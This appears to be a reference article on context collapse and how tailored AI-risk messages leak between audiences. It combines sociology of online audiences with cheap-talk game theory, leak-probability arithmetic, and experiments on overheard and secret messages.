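# Context collapse and the leakage of audience-specific AI risk messages online

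## What context collapse is and how a message reaches the wrong audience

Context collapse is the merging of audiences that a speaker would normally address separately. Suppose an advocate who worries about artificial intelligence (AI) tells a church group that AI threatens human dignity, then tells a union branch that it threatens jobs. Someone in each room films the talk, and a critic later posts the two statements side by side with the caption "Pick one". The advocate believes both statements, but the churchgoers now suspect that the talk about dignity was a sales pitch, and the union members suspect the same of the talk about jobs.

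Academic researchers, employees and executives of AI companies, advocacy organisations, politicians and campaign groups all warn about AI, and the harms they describe range from lost jobs to human extinction. Some of these warnings are public, such as those in social media posts, interviews and podcasts. Others go to a few people, in a briefing for officials, an internal memo or a group chat. Targeted ads fall between the two, because the buyer chooses who sees them but any viewer can copy them. Some campaigns also test which wording persuades which group.

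A tailored message has wording, emphasis or a messenger that someone chose for one audience. It leaks when it reaches any other audience, whether or not anyone broke a confidence, so a public talk in a church hall can leak just as a secret memo can.

### Separate audiences, from Goffman to Twitter

The idea of context collapse is older than the internet. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1959) treated ordinary conduct as a kind of theatre. People play different roles before different groups and protect each role by keeping the groups apart, which Goffman called audience segregation. When two audiences come "within hearing distance of each other", each finds it hard to believe that it is getting special treatment.

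Even a speaker who doesn't lie and says the same thing to everybody can disappoint listeners, if each of them thought the message was meant for them in particular. A nineteenth-century American guide to manners warned hosts that a visitor is pleased to hear that you are glad to see him, but resents it once he hears you say the same to twenty other people.

Goffman also described a "backstage", where performers drop the act and openly work on the impression they mean to give. The advocate's two talks were both performances, but a memo on whether "dignity" or "jobs" appeals more to churchgoers would be backstage material. A churchgoer who read it would see how the performance was put together, which is probably a worse discovery than overhearing the other talk.

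Broadcasting made it harder to keep audiences separate. The media scholar Joshua Meyrowitz argued in *No Sense of Place* (1985) that radio and television removed barriers between social situations. danah boyd's *Social Network Sites as Networked Publics* (2010) retells one of his examples, that of the 1960s civil rights leader Stokely Carmichael. Carmichael spoke in one style to black audiences and in another to white ones. On the air he had to choose between them, because no neutral style existed. He chose the style he used with black audiences, which alienated white listeners.

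boyd, a researcher of social media who writes the name in lower case, carried this over to the internet, first in a 2002 master's thesis that discussed "collapsed contexts" and then in *Taken Out of Context*, a 2008 dissertation on American teenagers. The phrase "context collapse" followed within a few years. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, used it for the way Twitter flattens several audiences into one.

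Their evidence came from asking Twitter users, on Twitter, whom they imagined reading their posts. They asked their own followers, people on the public timeline, the most-followed accounts and a middle group with 1,000 to 15,000 followers, and got 226 replies from 181 people. The replies were short and came from people who chose to answer, so they show what kinds of thinking existed in about 2009 but not how common each kind was.

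The replies describe an imagined audience, the readers a person has in mind while writing, who may have little in common with the actual readers. Some respondents pictured friends, some pictured fans, and some insisted that they wrote only for themselves. Several pictured an ideal reader much like themselves ("a fellow nerd", in one reply). An advocate who posts with fellow AI researchers in mind is also guessing who will read the post, and that guess shapes the vocabulary, the jokes and what the advocate leaves unexplained.

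Marwick and boyd found that users coped with context collapse in two main ways. One was self-censorship, in which users imagined a "nightmare reader", typically a parent, partner or boss, and posted only what that person could safely see. The other was balance, which meant mixing posts for different groups in a single feed. Brooks Bayne, who had 95,000 followers, used hashtags to sort his posts into "silos" that ran from politics to bacon, though anyone could still read all of them. Professional speakers can also use coded language, which works as long as nobody explains the code to the listeners it isn't meant for. George W. Bush, for example, alluded in speeches to hymns and Bible verses that evangelical listeners would recognise and others would not object to.

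Some respondents in the study regarded any deliberate management of an audience as phony, so evidence of tailoring can count against an advocate before anyone has looked at the content. The nightmare readers that respondents described were mostly people they knew. A political advocate also has to consider strangers who search for material to use against them, and it is much harder to write a clear sentence that no such stranger could use.

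### What storage, copying and search add

boyd named four properties of online content, and each does something different to a tailored message.

Online content persists because systems record it by default, and boyd thought it futile to try to track down and delete what had already gone out. A video of the church talk may still be online in two years, when few people remember what the pastor had asked or what the town was arguing about at the time.

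Digital material is also replicable. Nobody can tell a copy from the original, and because the material is easy to edit, people may pass on an altered version without realising it. A sentence from the union talk can therefore circulate without a qualifying clause and look just as authentic.

Scalability, the third property, means that content can reach an enormous audience, though Marwick and boyd noted that nearly all tweets have few readers. Content spreads when other people choose to amplify it, and boyd observed that what they amplify is often funny, crude, embarrassing or mean. A clumsy remark is therefore more likely to spread than the rest of an otherwise careful talk.

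Another of the four properties is searchability. The critic in the invented case did not need to attend either meeting, or even know in advance that both had happened, because a search for the advocate's name could turn up the two recordings. This may be the most important of the four properties for tailored messages. Each talk was harmless until someone compared it with the other, and search makes that comparison easy.

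Online, speakers also often lose the chance to adjust to an outsider, because they don't know the outsider is there. Goffman observed that when an outsider walks in on a face-to-face performance, the people already present may join the performer in switching to an act that suits the newcomer. boyd gives the example of running into one's boss while out with friends, which is awkward, but both sides know what has happened and can adjust.

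### Collusion, collision and the question of design

In 2014 the sociologists Davis and Jurgenson divided context collapse into context collusion, which is intentional, and context collision, which is unintentional. An advocate who invites a pastor and a union president onto one stage is creating a context collusion. Separate social circles have always met offline too, and a literature review the pair posted on The Society Pages in 2013 lists weddings and funerals as examples.

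The critic meant to bring the two audiences together and the advocate did not, so classifying the post depends on whose intention counts. If it is the speaker's, the post is a collision, even though the critic planned it. The sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom described this situation in *Forced Context Collapse or The Right to Hide in Plain Sight* (2015), an essay on news outlets that republish tweets. People who post publicly accept that strangers may read their posts, but they also expect to be one voice among millions with about the same reach. A large outlet can take that obscurity away without asking. McMillan Cottom granted that Twitter's terms of service allowed the practice and answered the moral question with a "maybe". She also pointed out that protest hashtags work the same way, so the technique is not limited to one political side.

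*Social Media Context Collapse* (2021) tested whether the speaker's intention changes how bad a context collapse feels. It gave hypothetical scenarios to 151 first-year university students who also had jobs, and measured loss of face and emotion. Context collapse affected both, but the follow-up analysis only partly supported an effect of intention. The study is also weak evidence about how a union would treat an advocate, because the students were imagining their own embarrassment.

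A more basic objection is that platforms do not cause context collapse. In *Social Media as Practices*, the anthropologist Elisabetta Costa draws on 15 months of fieldwork in 2013 and 2014 in Mardin, a town in southeast Turkey, and more than 100 in-depth interviews. People there commonly ran two, three or four Facebook accounts, often under false names, with a different circle on each, and one shopkeeper had twelve. Even the public Facebook wall had a familiar audience of relatives, friends and neighbours, and people behaved on it much as they did at weddings. Costa concluded that context collapse reflects Anglo-American habits of use that scholars had mistaken for properties of the technology.

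Pagh (2020), in *Managing Context Collapses*, a study of how 17 Americans fitted the internet into their days, takes Costa together with Davis and Jurgenson as showing that collapse is not built into platforms. That seems right but incomplete. Davis and Jurgenson themselves hold that platform architecture and user practice work in combination, and Costa's fieldwork also shows where separating audiences fails. The strongest fear about Facebook in Mardin was that somebody would steal a photograph and use it to dishonour a family. Separate accounts keep out a relative who isn't looking, but do little to stop a person inside the circle who wants to make a copy. boyd likewise warned that a motivated individual can often get round privacy settings, and advocates in a political fight should expect to face such people.

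### From tailoring to response

The route from one audience to another has six steps.

1. Tailoring: the speaker chooses words, emphasis or a messenger for one audience.
2. Capture: someone makes a copy that outlives the occasion, such as a recording, a screenshot or a forwarded email. The motive hardly matters yet, since an admirer's video serves a critic just as well.
3. Removal of context: the words lose their surroundings. Someone cuts a clip (a short extract) from a long recording, or repeats an answer without its question. Twitter users were already doing this in 2009, when, as Marwick and boyd noted, reposted messages often changed along the way and could lose all trace of their author.
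4. Reframing: a sharer supplies a new context, usually as a caption. One common form is the quote post, a repost with the sharer's own comment attached. "Pick one" is reframing; it turns two claims into a contradiction.
5. Spread to a hostile audience: other people repost the new version, which is called recirculation, until it reaches a group disposed to reject the speaker or to use the words against them.
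6. Response: the new audience reacts, the original audience hears about it, and the speaker explains, apologises or keeps quiet.

Real cases can skip or combine steps. A newspaper can print a memo in full, with nothing removed, and a large outlet that republishes a tweet may capture, reframe and spread it all at once. The process can also stop at any step, and many recordings are presumably never shared.

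A message's leak probability is the chance that it reaches a hostile audience from a given channel. Its leak cost is what the speaker then loses with other audiences. A channel's exposure combines the two, and one can be high while the other is low. A podcast is easy to clip but may contain little that its guest would mind repeating, while a strategy memo may never get out but could do great harm if it did.

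The speaker probably starts the response step at a disadvantage. According to the review on The Society Pages, people trust what others post about a person more than what that person posts. For example, they trust a photograph in which a friend has tagged someone more than a self-portrait. The research behind this finding concerned personal profiles. If the finding also holds for political clips, people will trust a critic's extract more than the advocate's explanation of it.

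### Three cases that look alike

A damaging post can be based on a true quotation taken out of context, a real inconsistency in what someone told different audiences, or a fabrication. These may look identical on a screen, but they need different replies.

Suppose a union member asks whether machines might be conscious, and the advocate answers, "I don't care about souls tonight, I care about your pay." If someone cuts the answer to its first six words, it will offend the church group. The advocate did say those words, but the full recording repairs most of the harm.

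Suppose the advocate told the church group that only a complete ban on advanced AI would be moral, and told a room of investors that no ban was necessary. Full recordings would make this worse, because the two statements conflict even in full context. The advocate would have to admit to a change of mind or lose the trust of at least one audience.

A fabrication attributes words to a speaker who never said them. boyd counted this among the ordinary ways people alter online content, alongside harmless ones such as removing red eye from photographs. The speaker has to show that they never said the words, which is difficult without a complete recording, so a group that bans recording to prevent leaks also gives up its best defence against forgery.

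The critic's post about dignity and jobs arranges two true quotations to look inconsistent. boyd has a good answer to people who call it deceitful to speak differently to different groups. Bilingual people choose a language to suit the company, and anyone explaining a subject allows for what the listeners already know. That defence covers differences in vocabulary and emphasis, but not incompatible promises. A rough test is whether the speaker could make both statements to both groups in the same room. "AI threatens dignity" and "AI threatens jobs" pass easily, but the two positions on a ban fail.

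Omission is harder to judge. An advocate who thinks extinction is the main danger, but talks to the union only about jobs, has said nothing false or contradictory. Goffman thought every performance over-communicates some facts and under-communicates others, so leaving something out cannot be dishonest in itself. Listeners can fairly complain, though, when the missing part would have changed their minds about giving support.

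## Formal models of speaking to two audiences in private and in public

Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have also studied whether a speaker could make both statements in the same room. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when listeners have reason to believe a speaker who addresses them together, and when they have reason to believe one who speaks to them separately. They found that speakers are not reliably more honest in one setting than in the other.

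Their model covers cheap talk, which means claims that cost nothing to make, that listeners cannot check and that do not bind the speaker. An example is "People inside the AI labs are privately terrified." A test result that anyone can reproduce is not cheap talk, because listeners can check it.

### One speaker, two listeners, two states

The speaker knows which of two states of the world is true. Two listeners, Q and R, know only how likely each state is. Each listener then picks one of two actions. She would pick her first action if she knew that state 1 held and her second if she knew that state 2 held. Neither listener cares what the other does.

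The speaker's payoff is the sum of a payoff from Q and a payoff from R. The speaker gets v1 in state 1 or v2 in state 2 if Q takes the action that fits the true state, and zero from her otherwise. The corresponding payoffs from R are w1 and w2. Zero is only a baseline, so a negative v2 means the speaker would rather Q were wrong in state 2.

Suppose the speaker talks to Q alone and she believes every word. In state 1 the speaker gets v1 for telling the truth and nothing for lying, so the speaker has no reason to lie as long as v1 is at least zero. The same is true of v2 in state 2. Q can trust the speaker only if both conditions hold. A speaker who would lie in state 2 says "state 1" in both states, so a sensible listener learns nothing from that message, even when it is true.

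In public, one statement reaches both listeners. The truth in state 1 then earns v1 + w1, and a lie still earns zero. Credible talk is therefore possible under these conditions:

- in private with Q, if v1 ≥ 0 and v2 ≥ 0
- in private with R, if w1 ≥ 0 and w2 ≥ 0
- in public, if v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0

Even when cheap talk can convey information, it may not, because there is always a stable outcome in which listeners learn nothing. If listeners ignore everything the speaker says, the speaker has no reason to choose words with care, and the listeners are then right to ignore those words.

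Farrell and Gibbons sorted the combinations into five cases. The payoffs in this table are invented, one set for each case.

| Case | v1, v2 | w1, w2 | Credible to Q alone? | Credible to R alone? | Credible in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −2 | yes | no | yes |
| Subversion | 3, 3 | −1, −4 | yes | no | no |
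| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | no | no | yes |
| No communication | 3, −1 | 1, −3 | no | no | no |

One-sided discipline and subversion differ only in how much the speaker cares about each listener. Suppose managers want investors to know how their firm is doing but want a possible competitor to think the market is not worth entering. If the managers care more about the investors, the investors' presence keeps a public statement honest, and the competitor learns something too (one-sided discipline). If they care more about the competitor, they will distort the statement, and the investors can't trust it either (subversion). This is probably why letters of recommendation are private, since a referee may be less frank if the candidate will read the letter.

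The surprising case is mutual discipline, in which a speaker whom neither audience should trust in private tells both the truth in public. For example, the founder of an AI company might apply for a government safety grant and for liability insurance. The company's new system is hazardous in state 1 and safe in state 2. In both states, the founder wants the grant officer (Q) to believe the system is hazardous and the insurer (R) to believe it is safe, so neither should trust what the founder says in private. In a joint meeting, any lie that helps the founder with one of them hurts the founder with the other, and with the payoffs in the table, the founder does best by telling the truth in both states. Farrell and Gibbons gave the example of a politician facing liberal and conservative constituents.

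Addressing several audiences at once doesn't make a speaker more credible if the speaker would mislead them all in the same direction. An advocate who wants every listener to believe the danger is grave, and would say so whatever the evidence, belongs in the "no communication" row.

The table has no row for a speaker whom each listener could believe in private but neither could believe in public, because two non-negative numbers have a non-negative sum and so this cannot happen with two states. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) adds a third state and finds that it can happen when the speaker reveals only part of the truth. A plausible example is a planner with two sponsors who share a general aim but hold opposite views on how to pursue it.

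Even when honest public talk is possible, the speaker may prefer to keep quiet. For example, a boss may have two candidates for one promotion, each of whom would leave if she learned that the other was getting it. The boss may keep both by saying nothing. Farrell and Gibbons expected some speakers in the mutual discipline case to refuse to speak in public but willingly make meaningless statements in private. An advocate whose two allies want incompatible versions of the same bill has a similar reason to avoid a joint meeting.

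Economists have since tested the model in a laboratory.

### When private talk may leak

In the 1989 model, each conversation is either wholly private or public. A briefing or a group chat is usually somewhere in between. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) named "private messages which become publicly known with some probability" as a subject for future research. The extension that follows was developed for this reference and is not a published result.

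Let the speaker talk to Q in private, and let p be the probability that R hears what the speaker said. In state 1 the truth earns v1 from Q for certain, and w1 from R if it leaks. A lie earns zero from Q, and zero from R if it leaks. If nothing leaks, R acts on her prior beliefs, and she does the same thing whether the speaker lied or not, so that part cancels. Talk with Q can then be credible if

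v1 + p·w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + p·w2 ≥ 0.

Setting p to 0 gives back the private condition, and setting it to 1 gives the public one.

In the subversion row, v = (3, 3) and w = (−1, −4). An advocate is backing a bill with two safety clauses and can save only one. A friendly legislator (Q) will push whichever clause she thinks is the advocate's priority, and an industry lobbyist (R) would attack the same clause if he knew. The lobbyist can do little harm to clause 1 and a great deal to clause 2. The two conditions are 3 − p ≥ 0, which always holds, and 3 − 4p ≥ 0, which fails once p exceeds 0.75. Beyond that point, an advocate who wants clause 2 does better to name clause 1. The legislator can work this out, so she can no longer rely on either answer, even before anything leaks. She only has to expect that the advocate is worried about a leak.

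For the founder in the mutual discipline row, with v = (3, −1) and w = (−1, 3), leaks have the opposite effect. The conditions 3 − p ≥ 0 and −1 + 3p ≥ 0 both hold once p reaches one third. The grant officer therefore has reason to believe the application only if the insurer has at least a one-in-three chance of seeing it.

For some payoffs, only a leaky channel works. With v = (1, −1) and w = (−2, 4), the speaker is not credible to either listener in full privacy, or to both in public. But private talk with Q that may leak is credible when p is between 0.25 and 0.5. Such cases may be rare in practice, but they show that a leaky conversation is not simply a compromise between a private one and a public one.

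These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that a leak is equally likely whatever the speaker says. That is doubtful, since boyd observed that people amplify what is funny, crude or embarrassing. If one answer leaks more easily than the other, R can also learn something from hearing nothing, and her default behaviour no longer cancels out of the sum.

The other assumption is that R believes what leaks. A real opponent might suspect that the leak was planted, or might see the words only with someone else's caption. If R believed leaks half the time and otherwise ignored them, the effective leak probability would be p/2. The advocate with the two clauses would then stay credible at any leak probability, and the founder would need a leak probability of two thirds instead of one third.

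*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) models leaks using a different kind of speaker, one who commits in advance to a rule for what to tell whom and keeps to it. In one example, a seller has three buyers. If the product is good, the seller recommends it to all three. If it is bad, the seller still recommends it every time to the most easygoing buyer, about half the time to the second, and one time in a thousand to the third, a sceptic. If the sceptic shares a "don't buy" message, the other two know that the product is bad, because the seller never sends that message about a good one. The seller's expected payoff from a bad product falls from about 0.9 to about 0.002.

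A leak from the easygoing buyer would have changed nothing, since that buyer always hears "buy". For advocates, the message most likely to cause trouble may therefore be the careful, doubtful one they wrote for sceptical researchers, if it reaches people who heard the confident version. In the seller's case, Haghtalab and colleagues recovered a payoff of about 0.22 by having the seller sometimes send "don't buy" even when the product is good, so that a single such message no longer proves the product is bad. That payoff is still about three quarters below the original, and the method only works for a speaker whom everyone trusts to follow the rule.

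### When tailoring is worth the risk

A speaker with no reason to lie still has to decide whether to tailor a message to its audience. Let G be how much more a tailored message gains with that audience than a message meant for everyone, p the probability that the tailored message leaks, and L the loss if it does. On average, tailoring gains G − p·L, so the speaker should tailor only if p is below G/L. This is simple arithmetic, not a published finding.

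If the loss from a leak (L) is ten times the gain from tailoring (G), tailoring is worthwhile only if the probability of a leak is below 10%. If a leak would also wipe out the gain, the limit becomes G/(G + L), or about 9%. If the gain survives a leak and G is larger than L, tailoring is worthwhile even when a leak is certain.

A survey experiment gives rough sizes for these effects. In *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, Hersh and Schaffner (2011) told 2,500 Americans about a fictional candidate for Congress who had vowed to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. On a scale from 0 to 100, average support was near 50 for the middle-class version and about 30 for most of the narrow ones. The narrow appeals mostly did little to raise support within the groups they named, which puts G close to zero. The exception was Republican candidates' appeal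 to religious conservatives, which won more support among born-again Christians than the middle-class version did. In the journal version, *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, Hersh and Schaffner (2013) concluded that the penalty from voters outside the group was large enough to cancel the gains from targeting.

Group size also matters. Union members made up about 7% of the sample. Suppose, generously, that a pro-union message won 20 points among them and lost 20 points among everyone else who heard it. Averaged over all voters, the gain G would be 1.4 points, and the loss L would be 18.6 points if a leak reached everyone. The candidate should then tailor the message only if the leak probability is below about 7.5%.

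Leak probability rises with the number of people who hear the message. If each of n listeners independently has a chance q of passing it to a hostile audience, then

p = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each listener has a 0.5% chance of leaking the message (q = 0.5%), the probability of a leak is about 9.5% in a room of 20 and about 63% in a room of 200. At this rate, the advocate with the two clauses would lose credibility in a room of 277 allies, and the founder would gain credibility in front of 81 grant officers. A speaker who accepts at most a 10% probability of a leak can address up to 21 people.

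But the gain often grows with the audience too. Suppose the speaker would lose 1,000 units from a leak and gain 4 units per listener from tailoring. In the room of 20, the speaker gains 80 and loses 95 on average, so tailoring is a mistake. In the room of 200, the speaker gains 800 and loses about 633 on average, so tailoring is worthwhile. Past a certain size, the message will probably get out anyway, and each extra listener adds more to the gain than to the average loss. This reasoning suits a rally better than a briefing, where most of the gain may depend on one official.

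The formula's weakest assumption is that listeners act independently. Listeners who trust one another, or who would all suffer from a leak, tend to stay quiet together, which makes p lower than the formula gives. Email can make p higher than the sender calculates, because each person who forwards a message increases n without telling the sender.

### Mixing public and private messages

Speakers can also publish one statement and then tell some people more. Goltsman and Pavlov studied this in a model where the truth can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely, instead of one of two states. Each of two listeners responds with a number, and the speaker wants both responses to match the truth. A listener may prefer to respond a fixed amount above or below the truth, and this amount is her bias. If the number is the severity of a risk, a listener with a bias of 0.25 always wants to react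 more strongly than the speaker thinks right.

In private, the speaker treats each listener separately and can credibly tell her something only if her bias is smaller than 0.25 in either direction. In public, the speaker talks as if to a single listener with the average bias. Two listeners with biases of −0.5 and 0.5 therefore learn nothing in private and everything in public. If the first listener is instead unbiased, she learns everything in private but nothing in public. Public talk suits audiences whose biases are far apart but moderate on average. When the average is extreme, the speaker does at least as well in private.

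Combining public and private messages can work better for the speaker than using either alone. In one example the biases are 0 and 0.25. The speaker announces in public whether the truth is above or below about 0.73, and gives the unbiased listener the exact number in private only if the truth is above that point. The speaker's expected loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 for the best purely public arrangement and 0.146 for the best purely private one. This modest gain comes from the public announcement, which prevents the speaker from telling one listener "high" and the other "low".

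The speaker has to withhold some information even from the listener who shares all the speaker's aims. If that listener always learned the exact number in private, the public announcement would matter only to the biased listener, who would then have no reason to believe it.

In another of their examples, a firm's managers meet a lender in private only when business is very good or very bad. Shareholders don't know what the managers said, but they learn something just from seeing that a meeting took place. News that an AI company had asked officials for a closed briefing could work the same way, even if its contents stayed secret.

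### Claims of fact, omission and emphasis

All these models concern whether what a speaker says is true. The advocate who spoke to a church group about dignity and to a union about jobs told neither anything false, so there was no lie for a second audience to deter. The model does apply if the "state" is the speaker's real priority. "What worries me most is your jobs" is a factual claim about the speaker that nobody can check. An advocate who wants support from both groups would be tempted to tell each that its concern matters most, like the politician with liberal and conservative constituents. In both cases, the remedy is to name the priority in front of both groups at once.

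*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2024) models a challenger who must tell voters the truth but can leave things out by being vague. The challenger's policy lies between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and the existing policy is at 0. In one example, the challenger tells left-wing voters that the policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, and right-wing voters that it is between −0.4 and 0.8. Each range is just attractive enough to win over the voters who hear it. The challenger needs both groups and wins 30% of the time with these private messages, but no public message could win that election. A right-wing voter who saw the left-wing ad would learn that the policy leans left on average, and would vote against it.

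Leaks here don't make the speaker more credible and only remove the advantage of targeting, so Titova recommended publishing all campaign ads. Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, likewise found that mutual discipline disappears when speakers can prove what they say. The idea that exposure makes a speaker more believable therefore applies to claims that nobody can check, such as forecasts and statements of motive, but not to an advocate's selective quotation of a published study.

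The assumption that payoffs add up also fails when the speaker only needs a majority. Salcedo (2019), in *Persuading part of an audience*, showed that a speaker in that position can gain credibility by telling the truth to some listeners and lying to others. *Going Public* (2026) instead finds an advantage in public talk, using a model in which a chairperson wants a committee to approve a project. Everyone knows that the chair wants every vote, so members learn nothing from private messages beyond the fact that the chair proposed the project. Public talk is never worse for the chair, and it is sometimes better, because the chair can openly side with one of two rival members and win that member's trust. An advocate counting votes for a bill would need to know who needs persuading and what they already suspect before applying either result.

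Farrell and Gibbons also deliberately left out reputation. This omission matters a lot for most advocates, who will face the same officials and journalists again next year. A leak does part of its damage by making listeners discount whatever the speaker says afterwards, on any subject. The break-even rule can include that damage in L, but someone has to estimate it because none of the formulas here gives a value.

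## Experiments on overheard, secret and out-of-context messages

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the Farrell and Gibbons model in a laboratory with 48 Princeton students, who used computers and were paid according to their results. The experiment began with pairs. A computer tossed a coin and showed the result to one student, the speaker, who sent the other, the listener, the message "Heads" or "Tails". The message could be false. The listener then chose one of two actions. Both students' payoffs depended on the coin and the action, so the researchers could control how far the students' interests agreed by setting the payoffs.

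Participants played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 rounds in threes, in which the speaker sent the same message to two listeners. Each three-person game joined two of the earlier two-person games, so researchers could directly compare what speakers told each listener alone with what they told both. The computer changed partners and roles every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

The table gives the share of messages that were true and the share that listeners acted on as if they were true. The theory predicts 100% for both where honest talk is possible and 50% where it isn't, because messages then carry no information.

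| Case | True, to first listener alone | True, to second listener alone | True, in public | First listener believed: alone, then in public | Second listener believed: alone, then in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% | 96% | 100% | 97%, 98% | 97%, 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% | 97%, 97% | 56%, 17% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% | 97%, 22% | 56%, 69% |
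| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% | 81%, 95% | 85%, 92% |
| No communication | 72% | 63% | 56% | 56%, 55% | 57%, 70% |

Speakers behaved largely as the theory predicts. In all ten comparisons between a private game and the public game built from it, their honesty rose, fell or held steady as predicted. The largest change came in mutual discipline, where the speaker is placed like the founder facing a grant officer and an insurer. Speakers told the truth 43% of the time to one listener in private and 63% of the time to the other, but 94% of the time when they addressed both together.

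Listeners were less astute and believed more than 80% of messages in the private versions of the mutual discipline game, although the theory gave them no reason to. Battaglini and Makarov suspect the conflict of interest was easy to miss because it arose after only one of the two coin results. Public talk made speakers far more honest but listeners only a little more trusting, because listeners had already trusted too much in private. An official who takes an advocate's word in a private meeting may be making the same mistake.

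In the subversion game, a friendly listener was joined by one whose interests opposed the speaker's. Honesty fell from 97% to 80%, a much smaller drop than the theory predicts, but the friendly listener overreacted and followed the message only 22% of the time. A listener who ignored the messages would have matched them about 50% of the time, so most friendly listeners were treating a usually true message as a lie. On these averages, they chose correctly about a third of the time, less often than if they had chosen at random.

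The second listener made a similar mistake in one-sided discipline, acting on 17% of messages when 92% were true. Battaglini and Makarov attribute this to the listener seeing the conflict with the speaker but overlooking the other listener, whose presence kept the speaker honest. This can be only part of the explanation, since listeners with the same conflict believed 56% of messages in private. In the games that were hardest for the second listener, mistakes fell with practice by just under two percentage points a round, but a hostile audience that sees one leaked statement gets no practice.

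Other laboratories have found weaker effects. Drugov, Hernán-González, Kujal and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment*, also found that people are more honest when they speak in public, but much less so than the theory predicts. Participants reasoned fewer steps ahead about the other players when they spoke in public. Li and Peeters, in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, cast the speaker as an established firm that wants two possible competitors to think the market is small. Speakers revealed more than the theory predicts. The competitors noticed, but did not make more efficient decisions about entering the market as a result.

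Battaglini and Makarov's experiment supports the basic model, but it cannot confirm the thresholds for leak probability in the model's extension, because every message in their games was either fully private or fully public. The players also knew one another's payoffs, whereas an advocate's audience has to guess at motives.

### Overheard conversations

The students in those games knew that the speaker was addressing them. People may be more inclined to believe a leaked message because they know it was meant for somebody else.

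Walster and Festinger tested the idea in 1962, in an experiment described in a social psychology textbook from Macmillan. Participants heard what seemed to be two graduate students talking in another room but was really a recording. Participants who believed they were eavesdropping were more likely to move towards the students' opinions than those who thought the students knew they were there, presumably because the eavesdroppers had no reason to think the students were adjusting what they said.

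The result fits research on forewarning. People find arguments on a subject they care about less convincing when they know in advance that the speaker means to persuade them. A campaign advertisement is recognisably an attempt to persuade, so it forewarns its audience in a way that an overheard remark does not. Advertisers make use of this by staging "private" conversations about washing-up liquid for viewers to overhear. A leak that looks staged would presumably lose this advantage.

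Brock and Becker (1965), in *Ineffectiveness of "overheard" counterpropaganda*, reported that being overheard did not make counterpropaganda, meaning a message intended to undo the effect of an opposing one, more persuasive. A warning about AI is counterpropaganda to anyone who has already heard that the danger is hype. Such people may not be moved by an overheard "I lie awake worrying about this", but may readily believe an overheard "Talk about jobs, they don't care about extinction", because it confirms what they already think of the speaker. If so, leaks to hostile audiences would tend to do harm without winning converts, but this is an inference from two old experiments on other subjects.

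### The secrecy heuristic

In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2013) reported three experiments on American foreign policy and found that people rate information more highly just because it was secret. The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is that secret information is probably good.

In the first experiment, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. The second used two real government papers from 1995 on whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets. Roggeveen (2013), in *Want your report to be read and believed?*, adds that the jets were going from Belarus to Peru, and that the State Department paper favoured intervention while the National Security Council paper opposed it. The researchers randomly presented one paper as formerly classified and the other as always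 public. Most participants thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned, whichever paper it was.

In the third experiment, which the researchers described in the New York Times article *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, participants read a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Some believed it had been secret, and others believed it had always been public. The first group found the memo more useful, important and accurate, and judged the council's decisions wiser. Everyone read the same memo, so the difference must come from whether they believed it had been secret.

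*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) gives average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11, which is not a large difference. Travers and colleagues suggested three causes for the higher ratings of secret information. First, secret information sometimes is better, as with a tip about a share price. Second, people know from gossip that secrets tend to be interesting. Third, governments go to great trouble to protect their secrets.

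These findings apply only partly to a leaked remark by an advocate. In the memo experiment, the participants who believed the document had been secret also believed the government had declassified it under the Freedom of Information Act, so nobody had broken a confidence. An official memo also has the authority of the institution that classified it, which a screenshot of a group chat lacks.

*Hacking the discourse*, a working paper from Stanford, reports an online experiment in which people generally judged leaked emails more credible than other political information from anonymous sources. This comparison doesn't show whether people also find a leaked email more credible than a statement somebody made openly under their own name.

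People may believe a leaked message over a public one because they know they hold back in public themselves. *Silence and Noise* (2026) surveyed social media users, who reported that their private beliefs differed from the opinions they expressed publicly and that they felt inclined to conform. About 29% said they amplified their true opinions online. Someone who behaves like this will probably assume that an advocate does too, and will take the leaked version as the real one whenever the two differ. An AI company employee who says "We're on track" on stage and "We aren't ready" in a chat will be judged by the chat. The private remark also runs against the employee's interests, and according to the Macmillan textbook, people find a speaker more trustworthy when that is the case.

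This matters for the break-even rule, under which a speaker should tailor a message only if the leak probability is below G/L. Suppose the loss from a hostile audience hearing a remark in public would be ten times the gain from tailoring. If the loss were 50% larger because the remark was leaked, it would be fifteen times the gain, and the highest acceptable leak probability would fall from 10% to about 7%. The 50% figure is invented. The gap of about half a point in the secrecy experiments suggests a smaller effect, though those participants rated documents rather than deciding whether to trust a person.

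### Believing the message, distrusting the speaker

People can rate secret information highly and still dislike secrecy. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, a survey experiment, gave respondents different government reasons for negotiating in secret. Respondents generally disliked the practice. They accepted it more readily when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less readily when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

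An advocate whose closed briefing leaks would therefore do better explaining that it described an unfixed security flaw, the kind of reason respondents accepted, than that supporters would have objected, the kind they disliked. Tailoring a message will often look to outsiders like an attempt to avoid such objections, even when the advocate only meant to be clear.

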